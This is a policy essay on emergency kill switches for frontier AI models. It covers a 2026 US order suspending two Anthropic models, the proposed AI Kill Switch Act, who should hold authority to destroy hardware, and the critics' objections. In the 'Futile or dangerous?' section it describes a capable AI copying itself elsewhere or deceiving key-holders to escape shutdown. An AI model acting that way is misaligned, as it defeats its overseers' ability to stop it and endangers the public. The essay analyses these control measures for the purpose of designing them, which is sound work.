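The US government has already forced the suspension of two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* dates the order to 12 June 2026. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

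The order affected far more people than it named because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply. Destruction is even less selective, since it cuts off every user permanently. The government also changed its position in under three weeks, and lifting the controls would not have restored access if Anthropic had erased the weights.

The legal basis was also unusual. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu complains that the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" because of the models' hacking abilities. It presents the AI Kill Switch Act as the remedy for both this case and the attack on Hugging Face.

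The bill may not cover either case. Hacking ability alone is not a covered incident. The Hugging Face attack began during an internal test of an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. If Congress wants emergency powers over such cases, it will have to change the definitions.

### Who should hold the authority?

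Judged on knowledge and speed, the developer has the best claim to order destruction. Its staff know what normal behaviour looks like and are already on shift when the alarm sounds. An outsider would probably need hours to understand the same readings.

A company may hesitate to destroy its own assets because it pays the whole cost of destroying them, while most of the harm from leaving them intact falls on other people. If it expects to pay for only a tenth of that harm, the harm needed to justify destruction to the company rises from the $1 trillion in the first example to $10 trillion.

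Bankruptcy makes the problem worse because a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, however much damage its model does. With p × q at 0.01, the most it could expect to save by firing is $5 billion, so a purely self-interested board would never sacrifice a $10 billion cluster at the first alarm. After a visible failure of the cut-off, p × q is 0.375 and that maximum rises to almost $190 billion. Disconnecting first therefore brings the company's interests much closer to everyone else's, though it doesn't remove the conflict. Insurance that paid for most of the hardware after a justified firing would help, but it shouldn't pay for all of it, because a company with an ageing cluster might then gain from an emergency.

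If a separate company operates the data centre, it controls the breakers and has no emotional or scientific investment in the model. It can also act if intruders have taken over the developer's offices. But it usually can't tell whether a tenant's model is misbehaving, it earns rent from that tenant, and its other tenants might sue if it makes the wrong decision. It is well placed to operate the network cut-off and supply one of the key-holders, but not to order destruction alone.

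A regulator can speak for the people who would suffer the harm and insist on a shutdown when a company refuses. It is also the only candidate likely to know about simultaneous trouble at several companies. Its main practical weakness is that it is slow. The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident. The California panel wants critical incidents reported within 48 hours, still about a hundred times the 27 minutes that a thief in the earlier example needed to copy a model.

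An official with the power to order destruction could also use the threat of it to extract favours from a company, or use it to punish one that had offended the government. A court that later ruled the order unlawful couldn't restore the model. WLRN reports that President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and an administration that shared his view might never order destruction, even when it was justified.

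A mixed panel prevents any one party from having sole control. For example, a seven-member panel that needs four votes to destroy the hardware could have two people from the developer, one from the data-centre operator, two from a regulator and two independent experts. The companies would have three votes together and the regulator two, so neither side could trigger destruction or block it alone.

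The independent experts are the weak point because they often hold the deciding votes. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reports. The California panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies hire them. Someone other than the developer should likewise appoint and pay the independent key-holders.

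Panel members may also be unreachable when a vote is needed. If each is unreachable three times in ten, a panel that needs four votes from its seven members will fall short about 13 per cent of the time. The members therefore need to be on a paid rota, near the site, with trained deputies.

It is sensible for the regulator and independent experts to do their slow work in advance. The regulator approves written conditions for triggering the self-destruct, the experts check them against the design, and the panel on duty decides only whether the conditions hold. Any one key-holder can still disconnect the network without consulting anyone. A government order to stop a model would use that reversible cut-off, and destruction would need the panel's votes even if a minister demanded it.

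### Futile or dangerous?

Critics of kill switches tend to argue either that they would not work or that they would do harm.

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." A stronger version of this objection is that the calculation at the start of this section wrongly treats the harm (H) and the chance that destruction works (q) as independent. A more capable system could do more harm, but it would also be better at copying itself elsewhere or deceiving the key-holders before they triggered the device. On this view, q is close to zero whenever H is enormous, so the calculation never justifies using the device.

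This argument is largely right about a system that has already beaten every other safeguard, but it is less convincing about more ordinary emergencies. Thieves who break into a building may be skilled and well funded but still unable to outwit everyone in it, and erasing the encryption key before they get it makes the disks they steal useless. A misbehaving model may also be confined to one cluster because it is too large to copy out quickly. The device is meant only to deny people or software the use of one site and the weights stored there.

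The second argument is that kill switches are themselves dangerous. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complains that good science fiction makes for bad policy. But kill switches could also do harm in a more realistic scenario. Suppose hospitals, banks and electricity grid defenders all come to rely on the same few models. An enemy who triggered the kill switches during a cyberattack would remove the defenders' tools when they needed them most, and an anxious official might do the same by mistake. Nvidia raised a related concern when it warned that kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

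The risk depends on how much one trigger controls. The critics are right to worry about a national switch for every major model, but a device wired to one hall puts only that hall at risk. If customers can move to another site within minutes, losing the hall is expensive but not catastrophic. If the hall is the only site serving a hospital network or a power company, the operator should set up a second site before installing the device.

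Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, defends the AI Kill Switch Act by comparing kill switches to brakes, which he calls the reason cars can go fast. The comparison suits a reversible cut-off, which operators would want to use often, but not the destruction of hardware. A company that considers destruction once a year should question whether its reversible controls work.
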